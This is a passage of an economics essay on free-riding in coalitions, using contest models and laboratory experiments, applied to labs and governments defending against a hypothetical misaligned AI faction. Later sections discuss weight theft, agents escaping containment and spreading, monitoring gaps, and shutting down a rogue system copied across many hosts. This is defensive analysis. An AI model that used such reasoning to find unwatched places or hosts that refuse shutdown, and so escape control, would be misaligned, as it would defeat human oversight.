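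Give each actor a capacity k, which stands for its size, and let effort x cost it

k × (x/k)^(1+a) / (1+a).

The marginal cost is then (x/k)^a, so it depends on the actor's effort relative to its capacity. If an actor splits in two, and each part has half the capacity and does half the work, the total cost stays the same. Any change in the odds after a split therefore comes from incentives alone.

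Let the adversary's capacity be 1 and the coalition's total capacity be K, divided equally among n members. Each member has a stake of v and the adversary has a stake of V. Each member does a share X/n of the coalition's total effort with a capacity of K/n, so x/k equals X/K. The two first-order conditions are

v × Y/(X+Y)² = (X/K)^a for each member, and

V × X/(X+Y)² = Y^a for the adversary.

Dividing the first by the second and rearranging gives

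(X/Y)^(1+a) = K^a × v/V.

If the coalition acts as one, it counts all n stakes, so n × v replaces v:

(X/Y)^(1+a) = K^a × n × v/V.

At a = 0, the first formula becomes X/Y = v/V, which is the valley's result. With rising costs, the coalition's resources also count, but the number of members still matters only through K and v.

Suppose the coalition has ten times the adversary's capacity, the adversary's stake is 100, and the members' stakes add up to 1,000. The table shows the coalition's chance of winning.

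| Cost elasticity | Ten members with 100 at stake each | A hundred members with 10 at stake each | Either coalition acting as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9% | 91% |
| 1 | 76% | 50% | 91% |
| 3 | 85% | 76% | 91% |

With quadratic costs, a coalition with ten times its adversary's resources wins 76% of the time if its ten members choose separately. If a hundred members share the same resources and the same total stake, the odds are even, and the advantage in resources is lost. The coalition loses less when costs rise faster, because small members need little incentive to contribute, while large ones soon need a lot to contribute more. In the extreme case, where each actor can do a fixed amount at almost no cost and nothing beyond that, everybody does that amount and free-riding disappears.

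Now suppose the coalition grows by admitting members who are each the same size as the adversary and have the same stake of 100. With quadratic costs, one such member wins half the time, ten win 76% of the time and a hundred win 91%. Each new member raises the coalition's chance of winning, even though free-riding keeps a hundred members below the 99% they would reach by acting as one.

With quadratic costs, a coalition of unequal members whose stakes are proportional to their capacities behaves like a smaller coalition of equal members. The size of that smaller coalition is the reciprocal of the sum of the squares of the members' shares of the resources. (Economists use the same sum, the Herfindahl index, to measure market concentration.) If one member has half of the resources and fifty others have 1% each, the coalition does about as well as four equal members, and wins 83% of the time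 with the numbers in the table. The large member supplies 98% of the effort, so Olson's exploitation of the great by the small still occurs when marginal costs rise.

### Stakes that shrink and stakes that don't

Dividing a coalition into smaller members may hurt it, depending on whether a member's stake shrinks along with its size. A company's market share is a stake that shrinks. If ten AI developers each break into ten firms that care only about their own profits, each new firm has a tenth as much to lose as its parent had, and the coalition moves from the first column of the table towards the second.

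Survival might be different. If the head of a lab fears being killed by a misaligned AI faction, that fear is as strong in a small company as in a large one. Suppose a hundred members each have 100 at stake in their survival. The coalition still has ten times the adversary's capacity, and with quadratic costs it wins 76% of the time, the same as with ten members. Dividing it further does no harm, although it would now win 97% of the time if it acted as one.

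This helps only if small members are willing to pay as much for survival as large ones, which is doubtful when they spend their own resources. Suppose spending 5% of national income is as painful for a small country as for a large one. For a country with a tenth of the income, a given amount of effort takes ten times the share, so it hurts ten times as much. Relative to the burden of effort, the small country's stake in survival is a tenth of the large country's, and dividing the coalition hurts the coalition just as it would if members were competing for market shares. The reassuring case fits best when decision-makers fear for their own lives but spend someone else's money, as the head of a company might.

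It is also unclear whether defence against AI has the rising costs that the argument needs. A government that spends a hundredth of one per cent of its budget on the problem could double that without giving up anything important, so its marginal cost would be nearly constant and the table's first row would apply. Defence may get more expensive because few people have the right skills, but then allies would add capacity by bringing engineers or computers that the coalition could not otherwise have used, not by hiring from the same small pool of specialists. This leaves open whether the coalition would hold most of the resources to begin with.

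### When taking part has a fixed cost

In Esteban and Ray's model, the first bit of effort is almost no burden, so everybody does at least a little. Real contributors often face some burden before they can do anything useful, such as the time it takes to understand the problem. *The Group Size Paradox Revisited* (Pecorino and Temimi, 2008) adds a small fixed cost of this kind to a version of the model without an opponent. With this cost, large groups again fail to provide the good if members have to share enough of it.

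Conlon and Pecorino (2022), in *Public good provision with participation costs*, showed that large enough groups fail even if there is only a little sharing of the benefit, contrary to what Pecorino and Temimi had thought. Suppose each person's benefit from a fixed total of contributions falls toward zero as the group grows, however slowly. In a large enough group, the gain from contributing rather than staying out becomes smaller than any fixed cost of participating, even if the payoffs from both choices are growing, so nobody contributes.

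A fixed cost also limits the advantage of size when the good is fully public. In the ten-village example, with quadratic costs and each village as large as the raider, the pass holds 76% of the time. Each village gains only about 1 by taking part, after subtracting the cost of its effort. If a village must also spend 2 to equip its men before they can fight, only five or six villages contribute in equilibrium, and the pass holds about 70% of the time. In a valley of a hundred villages, still only five or six would contribute. The other villages' men and money would make no difference, because no further village would gain enough to cover the cost of equipping its men.

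Larger groups can even be less likely to succeed when contributions are all-or-nothing. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, studied a good that requires some minimum number of volunteers, greater than one, who don't get their costs back if too few come forward. Suppose it takes two people to close a floodgate, each person has 100 at stake, and helping costs 30. If only two people live nearby, they can count on each other and the gate closes. If there are three and they can't agree who should go, each goes with a probability of about 82% in the best equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike, and the gate closes 91% of the time. With ten people, each goes only about 20% of the time, and the gate closes 63% of the time.

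## The case that it depends on how contributions combine

The models so far mostly add up members' efforts, but many defences don't work that way. A dyke lets the sea in at its lowest point, however high the rest of it is. A city ringed by anti-missile batteries needs only one of them to hit the incoming warhead. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) used both examples in *From weakest-link to best-shot* to argue that the amount of free-riding depends on the combination rule, which is how members' efforts make up the group's effort. The group's effort can be the total of their contributions (the sum rule), the smallest one (weakest link) or the largest (best shot).

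Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary groups underprovide public goods less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and more under the best-shot rule. He thought the weakest-link result explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their part. The experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* confirmed the ranking.

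The ranking is less reassuring when the group faces an opponent who responds. The table applies the three rules to the valley, where ten villages and a raider each have 100 at stake.

| Combination rule | What the villages spend when each decides alone | Chance of winning | Chance if a council decides for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 25 in total, split in any way | 50% | 91% |
| Weakest link | up to 25 each, or 250 in total | up to 50% | 50% |
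| Best shot | 25, paid by one village | 50% | 91% |

### A wall with ten sections

To get the weakest-link row, suppose the valley has a long wall instead of a pass. Each village must build its own section, and the raider attacks wherever the wall is lowest. Call the height of the lowest section z and the raider's effort y, so that the wall holds with probability z/(z+y). The raider's first-order condition is the same as before and gives

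y = 10√z − z,

which makes the chance of holding the wall √z/10.

A village that builds higher than its neighbours gains nothing, because the raider goes elsewhere along the wall. A village that builds lower saves 1 for each unit but weakens the whole defence. It therefore matches its neighbours as long as the last unit of height is worth at least 1 to it:

100 × y/(z+y)² ≥ 1.

This holds when y is at least z, which happens when z is 25 or less. Any common height above zero and up to 25 is therefore an equilibrium.

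A council deciding for all ten villages would also choose 25. Another unit of height is worth ten times as much to the council as to one village, but the council has to pay for it on all ten sections. The two factors cancel, so dividing the decision among the villages does not weaken the incentive to build. In the pass, a village could cut its spending because the others would make up the difference. Here the others cannot make up the difference, so no village can free-ride. Lee (2012), in *Weakest-link contests with group-specific public good prizes*, found that contests of this kind have many equilibria and that none of them has a free-riding problem.

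Under the weakest-link rule, ten villages spend 250 to get the even odds that 25 would buy under the sum rule, and uniting gains them nothing. Varian similarly finds that even with the best possible coordination, a computer system that depends on its weakest link is less reliable than one in which efforts add up, because each improvement requires more effort from every participant.

Splitting the coalition into smaller members does no harm here either. If a hundred villages shared the same wall and the same harvests, each would have a tenth as much to lose and a tenth as much wall to build, so 25 would still be the best equilibrium. Under the sum rule, the same split cut the chance of winning from 50% to 9%.

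### Settling on too little

The villages might never build to the best height. If everyone expects a wall of height 4, no village gains by building higher alone. The wall then holds one time in five, and each village nets 16 instead of the 25 it would net at the best height. All ten would prefer to build higher together, but each has to believe that the other nine will.

Lee points out that only one equilibrium is coalition-proof, meaning that no member or group of members could do better by changing their efforts together. In the valley, that is the equilibrium at 25, which is a reason to expect a group that can talk to end up there. Varian shows that building in turn also works. If each participant can see what the earlier ones did, only the best equilibrium remains, because the first to build knows that the others will match it.

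Cooperation is harder when members don't know each other's circumstances. Suppose each village has a 10% chance of being too poor to build at all, and only the village itself knows whether it is. The chance that all ten can build is only 35%. A village that can build knows there is a 61% chance that some neighbour can't, in which case its own section is wasted. The most it will spend falls from 25 to about 10, and the valley's chance of surviving falls to about 18%. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link"*, Barbieri and Malueg study groups whose members know only their own costs, and find that even the best equilibrium is inefficient.

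The same worry grows with group size, since a larger group is more likely to include somebody who can't keep up. That may be why Barbieri, Kovenock and colleagues find in *Group contests with private information and the "Weakest Link"* (2019) that members of a smaller group bid more aggressively than members of a larger one when the groups are otherwise alike. According to Boosey and colleagues, the paper also shows that members put in more effort when they can talk before choosing, even when what they say isn't binding.

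### The member who cares least

So far every village has had the same stake. When stakes differ, the member with the lowest stake determines the strength of the defense under the weakest-link rule. Take the three allies with 200, 100 and 50 at stake against an adversary with 100. Under the sum rule, the largest ally contributed everything and the coalition won 67% of the time. If each ally has to hold its own section of a wall, the ally with the smallest stake stops at about 11, the other two have no reason to build higher, and the coalition wins 33% of the time. Acting as one, the three would build to 29 and win 54% of the time. Division does lower the coalition's chance of winning when the members differ, but the cause is no longer free-riding, because the ally with the smallest stake builds its full share of a wall that is too low for the others.

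The larger allies can fix this by subsidising the smallest. Suppose the largest pays half of the smallest ally's bill. The smallest then behaves as if its stake were 100, all three build to 25, and the odds are even. After paying the subsidy, the largest ally expects 62.5 instead of 55.6, and the other two also gain. Lee finds the same incentive in an example with two members on each side, where those with high stakes gain by subsidising those with low ones.

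Changing only the rule for combining efforts can change which group is more likely to win. *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups* (Sheremeta, 2011) compares a group of three with stakes of 90, 15 and 15 to an opponent with stakes of 60, 30 and 30. Each group's stakes total 120. In theory, the first group wins 60% of the time if efforts add up or if only the best one counts, because its highest stake is 90 and its opponent's is 60. Under the weakest-link rule, where only the lowest effort counts, it wins a third of the time, because its lowest stake is 15 and its opponent's is 30.

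New members also have opposite effects under the two rules. Suppose a coalition has nine members whose stakes run in even steps from 20 to 180, against an adversary with a stake of 100. Under the sum rule, the member with a stake of 180 gives the coalition a 64% chance of winning. Under the weakest-link rule, the member with a stake of 20 limits that chance to 17%. Recruiting widely brings in members with low stakes as well as high ones. Varian concludes that as the number of participants grows, systems become more reliable if efforts add up and less reliable if the weakest link decides.

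The legal remedy also depends on how efforts combine. When they add up, Varian would fine whoever can prevent a failure at the lowest cost, and set the fine equal to the losses everyone else would suffer. Otherwise, the wrong participant may make the effort. For example, a rich village may defend the pass with expensive mercenaries while a poorer neighbour keeps its cheap, capable soldiers at home.

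Such a fine doesn't work for a wall, because every builder has to do their part. If one of them had to compensate the others in full for any breach, the others would have no reason to maintain their own sections. Varian recommends a negligence rule instead. A court sets a standard of due care, and anyone who falls below it pays for the losses. The builders then know what height to expect from one another, though the standard doesn't rule out every bad equilibrium.

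### Who takes the shot

Under the best-shot rule, a second contributor wastes its effort unless it outdoes the first. Only one ally contributes, and the allies have to work out which. Varian treated this case as equivalent to the sum rule, with the participant who gains most relative to its costs doing all the work. Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta (2013), in *Top guns may not fire*, show that other outcomes are also possible.

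In the three-ally example, suppose the middle ally, with 100 at stake, and the adversary each spend 25, so the odds are even. Under the sum rule, the largest ally would add to this. Under best shot, its first 25 units would only duplicate the middle ally's. If it spent more than that, its best choice would be about 46, which would leave it with about 84 on average. It does better by spending nothing, which leaves it with 100 on average.

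In general, an ally can sit back while a member with a lower stake pays if

its stake ÷ the payer's stake ≤ (1 + √p)²,

where p is the coalition's chance of winning with that payer. For the middle ally, p is one half and the limit is about 2.9, so the largest ally, with twice the stake, can leave the job to it. If the smallest ally paid, the limit would be about 2.5. The largest ally has four times the smallest ally's stake, so it would step in.

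The coalition therefore wins either 67% or 50% of the time, depending on which member the others expect to contribute. Chowdhury and colleagues call the 50% outcome exploitation of the small by the great, the reverse of Olson's pattern. They think it may explain why powerful countries join alliances, since the largest member gains nothing from an alliance in which it always contributes.

Allies who can't agree on who will contribute may do worse than one ally alone. In Barbieri, Malueg and Topolyan (2013), *The Best-Shot All-Pay (Group) Auction with Complete Information*, the side with the single highest effort wins for certain, and several members of a group may each choose their effort at random. Sometimes they duplicate each other's work, and sometimes nobody does much. In the valley, this approach implies that one village alone against the raider wins half the time, two villages win 42%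 of the time, and ten win 38% of the time. Each of the ten contributes nothing 90% of the time, and about a third of the time none of them contributes. Barbieri and colleagues also find that larger groups are less likely to win, so the group-size paradox reappears in a contest where the prize is wholly public.

Boosey and colleagues compared best-shot contests in which members know nothing about each other with contests in which they learn who else in their group has joined and how much each of them values winning. Total investment is higher when members have this information, because they no longer have to guess who their group's natural champion is.

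### When one breach is enough

The raider at the wall attacked once, at the lowest point. A stronger raider could attack every section at once and would need to break through only one. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) analyses a defender in this position, who must win on every front while the attacker needs to win on only one.

Suppose an attacker and a defender each have 100 at stake, the defender must win every front, and each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the spending there. With one front, each spends 25 and the defender nets 25 on average. With two fronts, each spends 12.5 per front. The defender wins both only a quarter of the time, so it spends 25 to keep an average of 25 and nets nothing. With three fronts, matching the attacker everywhere would cost the defender about 19 to keep an average of 12.5, so it does better to give up. Clark and Konrad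 find that in equilibrium defenders sometimes surrender without a fight, and that with enough fronts the defender's expected gain is zero even if it has an advantage on each one.

Free-riding does not cause this problem, so a united defender has it too. The remedy is to have fewer fronts. A coalition that adds members also adds fronts if each new member brings something for the attacker to break into. The previous arguments for large coalitions leave out this disadvantage of size.

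If there are several attackers, they may free-ride too. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a contest between weakest-link defenders and attackers for whom only the highest individual effort counts. If stakes are equal, only one attacker is active in the coalition-proof equilibrium, and the others free-ride on that attacker.

### Defending yourself and fighting the enemy

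A village can also spend money on diverting the raider to somebody else. Suppose two villages each have 100 to lose and one raid is certain to come. Each can build a wall around its own houses, and the raider is more likely to attack the village with the smaller wall. If a village's chance of being the target equals its neighbour's share of the total spending on walls, each village spends 25. The walls are then equal, so the villages have spent 50 between them and each still has a 50% chance of being raided, the same as with no walls.

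The villages could instead have sent patrols to find the raider's camp. Suppose each unit spent on patrols cuts the chance of a raid by 1.5 percentage points. That cut is worth 1.5 to the two villages together but only 0.75 to either one, so neither pays for patrols. If they had spent their 50 on patrols instead of walls, the chance of a raid would have fallen to 25%.

*Global Terrorism: Deterrence versus Pre-emption* (Todd Sandler and Kevin Siqueira, 2006) models the same choice for governments that face terrorists. Attacking the terrorists reduces the threat to every country, so governments usually do too little of it. Guarding one's own airports and embassies diverts attacks to other countries, so governments that care only about damage at home do too much of it. A divided coalition can thus spend too little on one defence and too much on another, so a large total budget is weak evidence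 that the coalition is well defended.

The overspending depends on where the damage falls. Sandler and Siqueira also considered terrorism that threatens a country's people and property abroad. A government then gains less from diverting an attack, since its own citizens may be among the victims elsewhere, and it spends too little on protection as well. In their model, having one country move first tends to reduce the waste on protection but worsens the shortage of action against the terrorists. Varian similarly found that when efforts add up, letting one participant commit before the other never raises reliability and may lower it, because the first mover can leave the work to the second.

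AI developers face both kinds of damage. If a lab fears ordinary theft, bad publicity or lawsuits, the harm falls mostly on the lab itself, and being a harder target than its rivals may be enough. If the danger is a misaligned AI faction looking for computers to run on, a lab gains little by keeping the faction out if it succeeds at another lab. Labs may therefore overspend against the first danger and underspend against the second.

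### Which rule fits which AI defence

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Securing them looks like a weakest-link problem across labs, because an AI faction or a thief needs only one successful theft, and excellent security at four labs doesn't protect the weights at a fifth. Containing AI agents, which are models that act on computers with little supervision, is similar if a single escape would let them spread. On this view, each additional lab that can build a dangerous model adds another place to defend, and the leading labs would gain more by helping the most careless lab than by further improving their own defences.

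The weakest-link rule is open to dispute. The labs' models aren't equally dangerous, and a theft from a lab that is years behind may not matter. If others could hunt down an escaped copy, their efforts would partly make up for the breach, and the sum rule would be closer to the truth. Inside a single lab, the best layer of defense may decide the outcome, at least if the layers don't share a flaw, because an agent that has to get past access controls, a monitoring system and a block on outside connections fails if any one of them works.

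Monitoring and incident reporting mix all three rules. Reporting a new form of deception is a best-shot problem, because once one lab publishes what it saw, every other lab can look for it. Each lab may therefore wait for another to bear the embarrassment. Reports add up when a pattern is visible only after many labs pool small oddities that mean little separately. Coverage is a weakest-link problem if the faction needs only one place where nobody is watching.

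Cheng (2005) shows in *Redundancy and Reliability* that a system with more redundancy can be less reliable because the people in it free-ride, so assigning more people or firms to watch the same system isn't a simple fix. Suppose a missed warning would cost each reviewer 100 and reading the logs costs 10. A single reviewer always reads them. If there are two reviewers and each has to guess whether the other will read them, there is a 1% chance that neither does. With ten reviewers, the chance that nobody does is almost 8%. Naming one person as responsible avoids this.

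The most natural best-shot case is finding a reliable alignment method, a way to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Hirshleifer associated the best-shot rule with a single overwhelming prize that anyone's effort might win, and a lab that found and published such a method would solve the problem for everyone. The danger is then that a government with a lot at stake leaves the work to a lab with less at stake, or that labs unknowingly repeat each other's experiments. However, research often advances through many partial results, and then efforts add up. A method that works on one lab's models might also fail on another's, so each lab would need its own.

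A method that works everywhere still does nothing at a lab that doesn't use it. If using it is expensive or makes models less capable, adoption becomes a weakest-link problem, and the lab with the least to lose determines how well everyone is protected. Publishing the method solves the research problem but not the adoption problem. Making the method cheaper to use helps with adoption, for the same reason that subsidizing the smallest ally raised the whole wall.

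The way efforts combine to shut down a rogue system may change over time. While the system runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off alone, and nobody else's effort matters. Once copies are running in many countries, every host has to act, and one that refuses can keep the system going. Whether this is a weakest-link problem depends on what the surviving copies could do. If a few copies on one company's servers could rebuild the whole system, one refusal undoes the other hosts' work. If the system's power depends on how much computing it controls, each data centre that cuts it off weakens it a little, so the efforts add up and hosts can free-ride as the ten villages at the pass did.

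## The case that people and institutions overcome free-riding

The models assume that each member of a coalition weighs only what it gains from contributing against what it gives up. In laboratory experiments that put people in this position with real money at stake, most groups put in far more effort than the models predict. Allies can also make contributing more worthwhile for each member by fining those who hold back, rewarding those who give, or promising to match what others give.

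### Four players against one

*Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2007) reports a contest at the University of Nottingham that closely matches the valley. In each of 20 rounds, every student received 1,000 points and could spend any number of them on tokens for their side. A lottery wheel gave each side a chance of winning equal to its share of the tokens. Every member of the winning side then received 1,000 points, whatever they had spent. Students kept the same anonymous teammates and opponents throughout, and after each round they saw what each teammate had spent.

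Some students played one against one, some played alone against a team of four, and some played four against four. In a fourth version, also four against four, teammates could punish each other after each round. The formulas predict that each side will spend 250 points in every version, regardless of how many members it has. The table shows each side's average spending per round in the last five rounds.

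| Contest | Predicted, per side | Actual, per side |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | 250 | 448 |
| One against four | 250 | 347 by the single player, 612 by the team |
| Four against four | 250 | 642 |
| Four against four, with punishment | 250 | 1,530 |

Over all 20 rounds, teams that could not punish spent an average of 1,035 points, more than four times the prediction and about twice the 498 that single players spent.

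The contests of one against four are the best test of a coalition facing a unified adversary. The team outspent its opponent by 118% over the whole experiment and by 77% in the last five rounds, when it spent an average of 612 against the opponent's 347. Those averages would give the team a 64% chance of winning, compared with the predicted 50%. Against an opponent spending 347, four students who each cared only about their own points would have spent a total of 242, while a leader choosing for all four would have spent 831. The team's spending was nearly two-thirds of the way from the lower figure to the higher one, so its members overcame much of their free-riding but not all of it. The single player spent about twice the most profitable amount and came out only about 15 points ahead per round.

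Other details of the experiment favour the theory somewhat more. Teams facing a single player spent 589 points less per round in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Their spending seemed to have settled by the last five rounds, but nobody knows whether it would have changed over another 20. In those last five rounds, the difference in spending between teams fighting teams (642 points) and individuals fighting individuals (448 points) was no longer statistically significant, although teams were still clearly outspending single opponents.

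Free-riding also persisted inside the teams. In the last quarter of the contests against a single player, the member who gave least spent only 9% as much as the member who gave most. The top contributor spent about as much as the lone opponent, so the team's advantage came from the other three members. In the valley, the newcomer's contribution led the others to cut back, but in these contests top contributors spent more after a round in which another teammate had been generous. The rest responded more to whoever had given least, perhaps to avoid being exploited.

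### Other contests between large and small groups

Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2011) also compared one against four with four against four. Sheremeta reports that they too found that group effort rose with group size, so the small side was unlikely to win. Ke (2013) found the same for two against one. In a 1989 experiment by Rapoport and Bornstein, teams of three faced teams of five, and each player chose whether to contribute. Members of the larger team contributed less often, as Olson would expect, but their team still won more often. Levine and Palfrey (2007) found both patterns in experiments on voting. In every experiment on group size that Sheremeta reviewed up to 2015, the larger group was more likely to win, even when theory predicted the opposite.

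One of these experiments was designed to favor the small team. In Kugler, Rapoport and Pazy (2010), *Public Good Provision in Inter-team Conflicts*, three students competed with five for a prize of 150 points, which the winners split equally, so each student stood to win 50 points on the smaller team and 30 on the larger. Every point a student contributed returned half a point to each member of the team, including the contributor, whose net loss was therefore half a point. The predicted contributions were 7.8 points from each member of the small team and 2.8 from each member of the large one, which would give the small team a 63% chance of winning. In fact, members of the larger team contributed more each, and the larger team was more likely to win.

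That result is weaker evidence against Olson than it looks. Each student had 40 points to spend, so the larger team was also richer, and Kugler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of size and wealth. The half-point return also meant that a point given produced 2.5 points for the larger team as a whole, compared with 1.5 for the smaller one, so a student who cared about teammates had a better reason to give in the larger team even without a contest.

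In the Munich experiment, two allies faced one opponent and together put in half the opponent's effort, according to the press release on the published study. If that is right, the experiment fits the pattern poorly. But the allies had to split the prize, so each had half as much at stake as the opponent, which suggests that stakes still matter.

The main reason for caution about the contests of one against four is that the single player had 1,000 points to win, while the team had 4,000 between them. If the single player had also had 4,000 at stake, its best response to the team's 612 points would have been 953, and it would have won 61% of the time. Kugler and Bornstein (2013), whose results Sheremeta cites, tested single players who played the role of a whole group and found that they were usually more likely to win against a group. The laboratory evidence therefore suggests that a coalition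 beats a lone opponent that stands to gain as much as one of its members, but often loses to one that stands to gain as much as all of them combined.

### Why people spend so much

Sheremeta describes several explanations for the overspending. People overspend even when they compete as individuals, by a median of 72% in 30 experiments on such contests. They may enjoy winning for its own sake, want to beat others rather than earn as much as possible, or make mistakes. People are also more cooperative than the models assume, and often contribute to a common pot when keeping their money would pay better, perhaps from generosity, a sense of fairness or dislike of inequality.

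A third explanation combines the first two. People may be generous towards their own group and hostile towards outsiders, a pattern that biologists call parochial altruism, or they may identify with the group so strongly that they stop separating its interests from their own. Most studies find the generosity, but fewer find the hostility. *In-Group Versus Out-Group Preferences in Intergroup Conflict* (Chowdhury, 2025) reports an experiment on contests between two groups over a public good, and notes that earlier experiments on group identity did not try to separate the effects of generosity and hostility.

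These explanations have different consequences for a coalition with a unified adversary. If people overspend because they like to win, a human adversary overspends too, as the single players in Nottingham did, and the extra effort partly cancels out. Overspending that comes from cooperation within the group helps only the side with several members. Sheremeta notes that overspending is much larger in contests between groups than between individuals, so competitiveness alone is unlikely to explain all of it. This is the best evidence that being in a group adds something the models leave out.

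Contests between groups also raise output when the effort is real work rather than points. In 1993, Erev, Bornstein and Galili had people pick oranges. They paid some people for what they picked themselves and others an equal share of what their group picked. A third set competed as groups, with a bonus for the more productive one. Output was 35% higher in the competition and tended to rise over time, while it fell under the other two schemes.

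Laboratory groups also respond to the combination rule roughly as theory predicts. Sheremeta tested his 2011 predictions for the three rules on teams of three students, each with one strong member, who valued the prize most, and two weaker ones. Total effort was highest when members' efforts were added together, but the weaker members often left the work to the stronger one, who sometimes earned less than they did. Under the weakest-link rule there was almost no free-riding, and strong and weak members spent similar amounts. These groups could have settled on a low common effort, but their members learned to coordinate. In later experiments, most groups cooperated at a very high level once members could talk.

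Under the best-shot rule, the strongest members contributed most of the effort. Chowdhury and colleagues thought that a weaker member could contribute while the strongest sat back, but this does not seem to have been the usual outcome. However, this evidence comes from the only best-shot experiment on group contests in the review. In all these experiments, each unit of effort cost the same, so they can't show whether rising costs help large groups as much as Esteban and Ray's model implies.

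### Fines and punishment

Selective incentives were Olson's remedy for large groups, and the valley example shows how large a penalty has to be. Suppose the council wants 83 units of effort. The last unit is worth 1 to the valley but only 0.1 to the village that supplies it. A fine of 0.9 for each unit a village falls short would close the gap. If every village believed the council would collect the fine, none would have to pay it.

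Punishment is itself a public good, with its own free-riding problem, because the punisher gives something up and everyone else benefits. In the fourth version of the Nottingham experiment, a student could give up one point to take three points from a teammate. A purely self-interested student would never do this in the last round, because there is nothing left to gain. Everybody can foresee that, so the threat of punishment is also empty in the round before, and so on back to the first.

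Students punished anyway, each spending about 40 points per round on it, with no decline towards the end. Abbink and colleagues found that those who contributed most did most of the punishing, and that students were punished more the further they fell below their team's average. Those who contributed more than the average weren't punished. The lowest contributor's spending rose to 52% of the highest contributor's, compared with 12% in teams that couldn't punish. Total spending rose from 642 points per team to 1,530.

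Both teams did this, so neither gained an advantage. Including the points that students lost to punishment, each team used up about 2,170 points per round, almost nine times the prediction. Since each team won the 4,000 points about half the time, it lost about 170 points per round on average. Without punishment, a team would have gained about 1,360 points.

The result might be very different against a single adversary, which has no teammates to punish. If a team spent 1,530 points, a lone opponent with 1,000 at stake would gain only about 0.65 points from its first point of effort, so it would do best to spend nothing. This is only a calculation, because the experiment did not include punishment in the contests of one against four. But Sheremeta reports that when Sääksvuori, Mappes and Puurtinen (2011) had groups with punishment compete against groups without it, the groups with punishment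 did better.

Allies outside a laboratory need a penalty that hurts the free-rider more than the punisher. The experimenters provided one that took three times as much from the free-rider as from the punisher, and a computer carried it out. A state can, at little cost to itself, fine a company that operates on its territory. But states have no common government to fine them, so they have to use measures such as tariffs or withholding supplies, which may cost the punisher nearly as much as the target. They also risk retaliation. The Nottingham students could retaliate only in later rounds, without knowing for certain who had punished them.

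### Talking and leadership

In many of the experiments Sheremeta reviews, letting group members talk to each other improved cooperation. He notes that communication helps a group act like a single player, which is what the villages' council was supposed to achieve. The improvement is surprising if people are purely self-interested, because a promise to contribute isn't binding, and under the sum rule the person who makes it still gains by breaking it.

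Like punishment, communication within groups made contests between them more wasteful, because both sides fought harder. When Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang let groups choose whether to communicate, the groups consistently did so even though they ended up with lower payoffs. A coalition facing a unified adversary has a better reason to communicate, because its opponent already acts as one and has nothing to gain from internal communication.

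A leader can also help, even without the power to command. In an experiment by Eisenkopf (2014), a leader recommended how much effort members should put in. Members adjusted towards the recommendation, most of all when the leader received a fixed payment rather than one that depended on the result. Effort was highest under leaders who profited from high effort and lowest under those who profited from low effort. If allies behave the same way, they would be more willing to follow a neutral secretariat than the ally with the most to gain, but a leader who wants a lot of effort would still be useful.

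Deck, Foster and Song (2015) studied alliances against an attacker who sees its targets' defenses before choosing whether to strike. Their model predicted that allying would raise the defenders' payoffs but make a successful attack more likely, because allies would spend less on defense. In the experiment, payoffs rose as predicted, but successful attacks became less likely. This attacker is closer than the raider to a cautious adversary that waits for weakness, and the coalition still did better than predicted.

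### Rewards for effort

If victory brings something that the winners can divide, they can reward effort directly. Shmuel Nitzan proposed a simple rule in 1991. Suppose a group has N members, a share d of the prize goes to members according to effort, and the group splits the rest equally. A member who contributes x of the group's total X then receives

d × x/X + (1 − d)/N

of the prize. When d is 0, everyone gets the same and free-riding is at its worst. When d is 1, a member who contributes nothing gets nothing.

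In the contest of three against five, theory predicts that each student will contribute 32.8 points if the prize is divided entirely by effort. Under an equal split, it predicts 7.8 points from each student in the group of three and 2.8 from each in the group of five. Kugler and colleagues found that dividing the prize by effort did raise contributions, as did the two other experiments on the same question that Sheremeta reviews. In one of those two, by Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport (2006), the theory predicted average contributions almost exactly under that rule, and students gave more than predicted only when they split the prize equally. Students may therefore exceed the prediction most when the incentive to free-ride is strongest.

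Nitzan and Ueda, in *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests*, asked what happens if each group chooses its own d before the contest, and outsiders can't see the choice. As in Esteban and Ray's model, the prize is partly public and partly private, and marginal cost rises with effort. Paying entirely by effort isn't always best for the group, because members may then work too hard, competing with each other for larger shares. In the simplest version, where a member's public and private benefits add up, the best choice is

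d = (1 − p)/s,

where p is the group's chance of winning and s is the private share of what a member stands to gain. At this value of d, each member puts in exactly the effort that a planner for the whole group would want.

Suppose a group of ten has an even chance of winning, and each member would get 20 from the public part of the prize and 80 from an equal share of the private part. Then s is 0.8 and d is 0.625, so the group should distribute five-eighths of the private part according to effort. A group with a better chance of winning can share more equally, because its members have less reason to increase their effort. When groups set d this way, the larger group always has the better chance of winning unless the prize is purely private. This result is stronger than that of Esteban and Ray, who assumed that the winners split the private part equally.

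Under this formula, a sharing rule can get members to contribute what is best for the group only if the private share of the benefits is at least as large as the group's chance of losing, because d can't exceed 1. If the ten members' benefits were reversed, with 80 public and 20 private, d would have to be 2.5, so even dividing the whole private prize according to effort would leave members contributing too little. When victory brings only safety, as for the villages, there is no private prize to divide.

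A coalition against a misaligned AI faction is closer to this last case, so it would have to create private rewards, for example by paying labs for each useful piece of defensive work. Contributing to a fund for those payments is again a public good. A government can solve this for its own firms with taxes, which is Olson's answer. Nitzan and Ueda also assume that group members are alike and that the group follows its announced rule after winning. They suspect that the group-size paradox would return if members couldn't commit to a rule and fought over the prize.

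### Matching what others give

A promise to match other members' contributions reduces free-riding even when there is no prize to divide, because each unit a member spends buys more than one unit of effort.

Suppose the friendly king offers to match each unit the villages pay for, instead of giving them soldiers outright. A village then gets two units for the price of one and behaves as if its stake were 200 rather than 100. The villages pay for about 22 units, the king pays for another 22, and the pass holds 67% of the time. If he had simply given them 22 units, they would have cut their own spending to about 3, and the odds would have stayed even. The king spends the same amount in both cases, but only the matching offer strengthens the defence.

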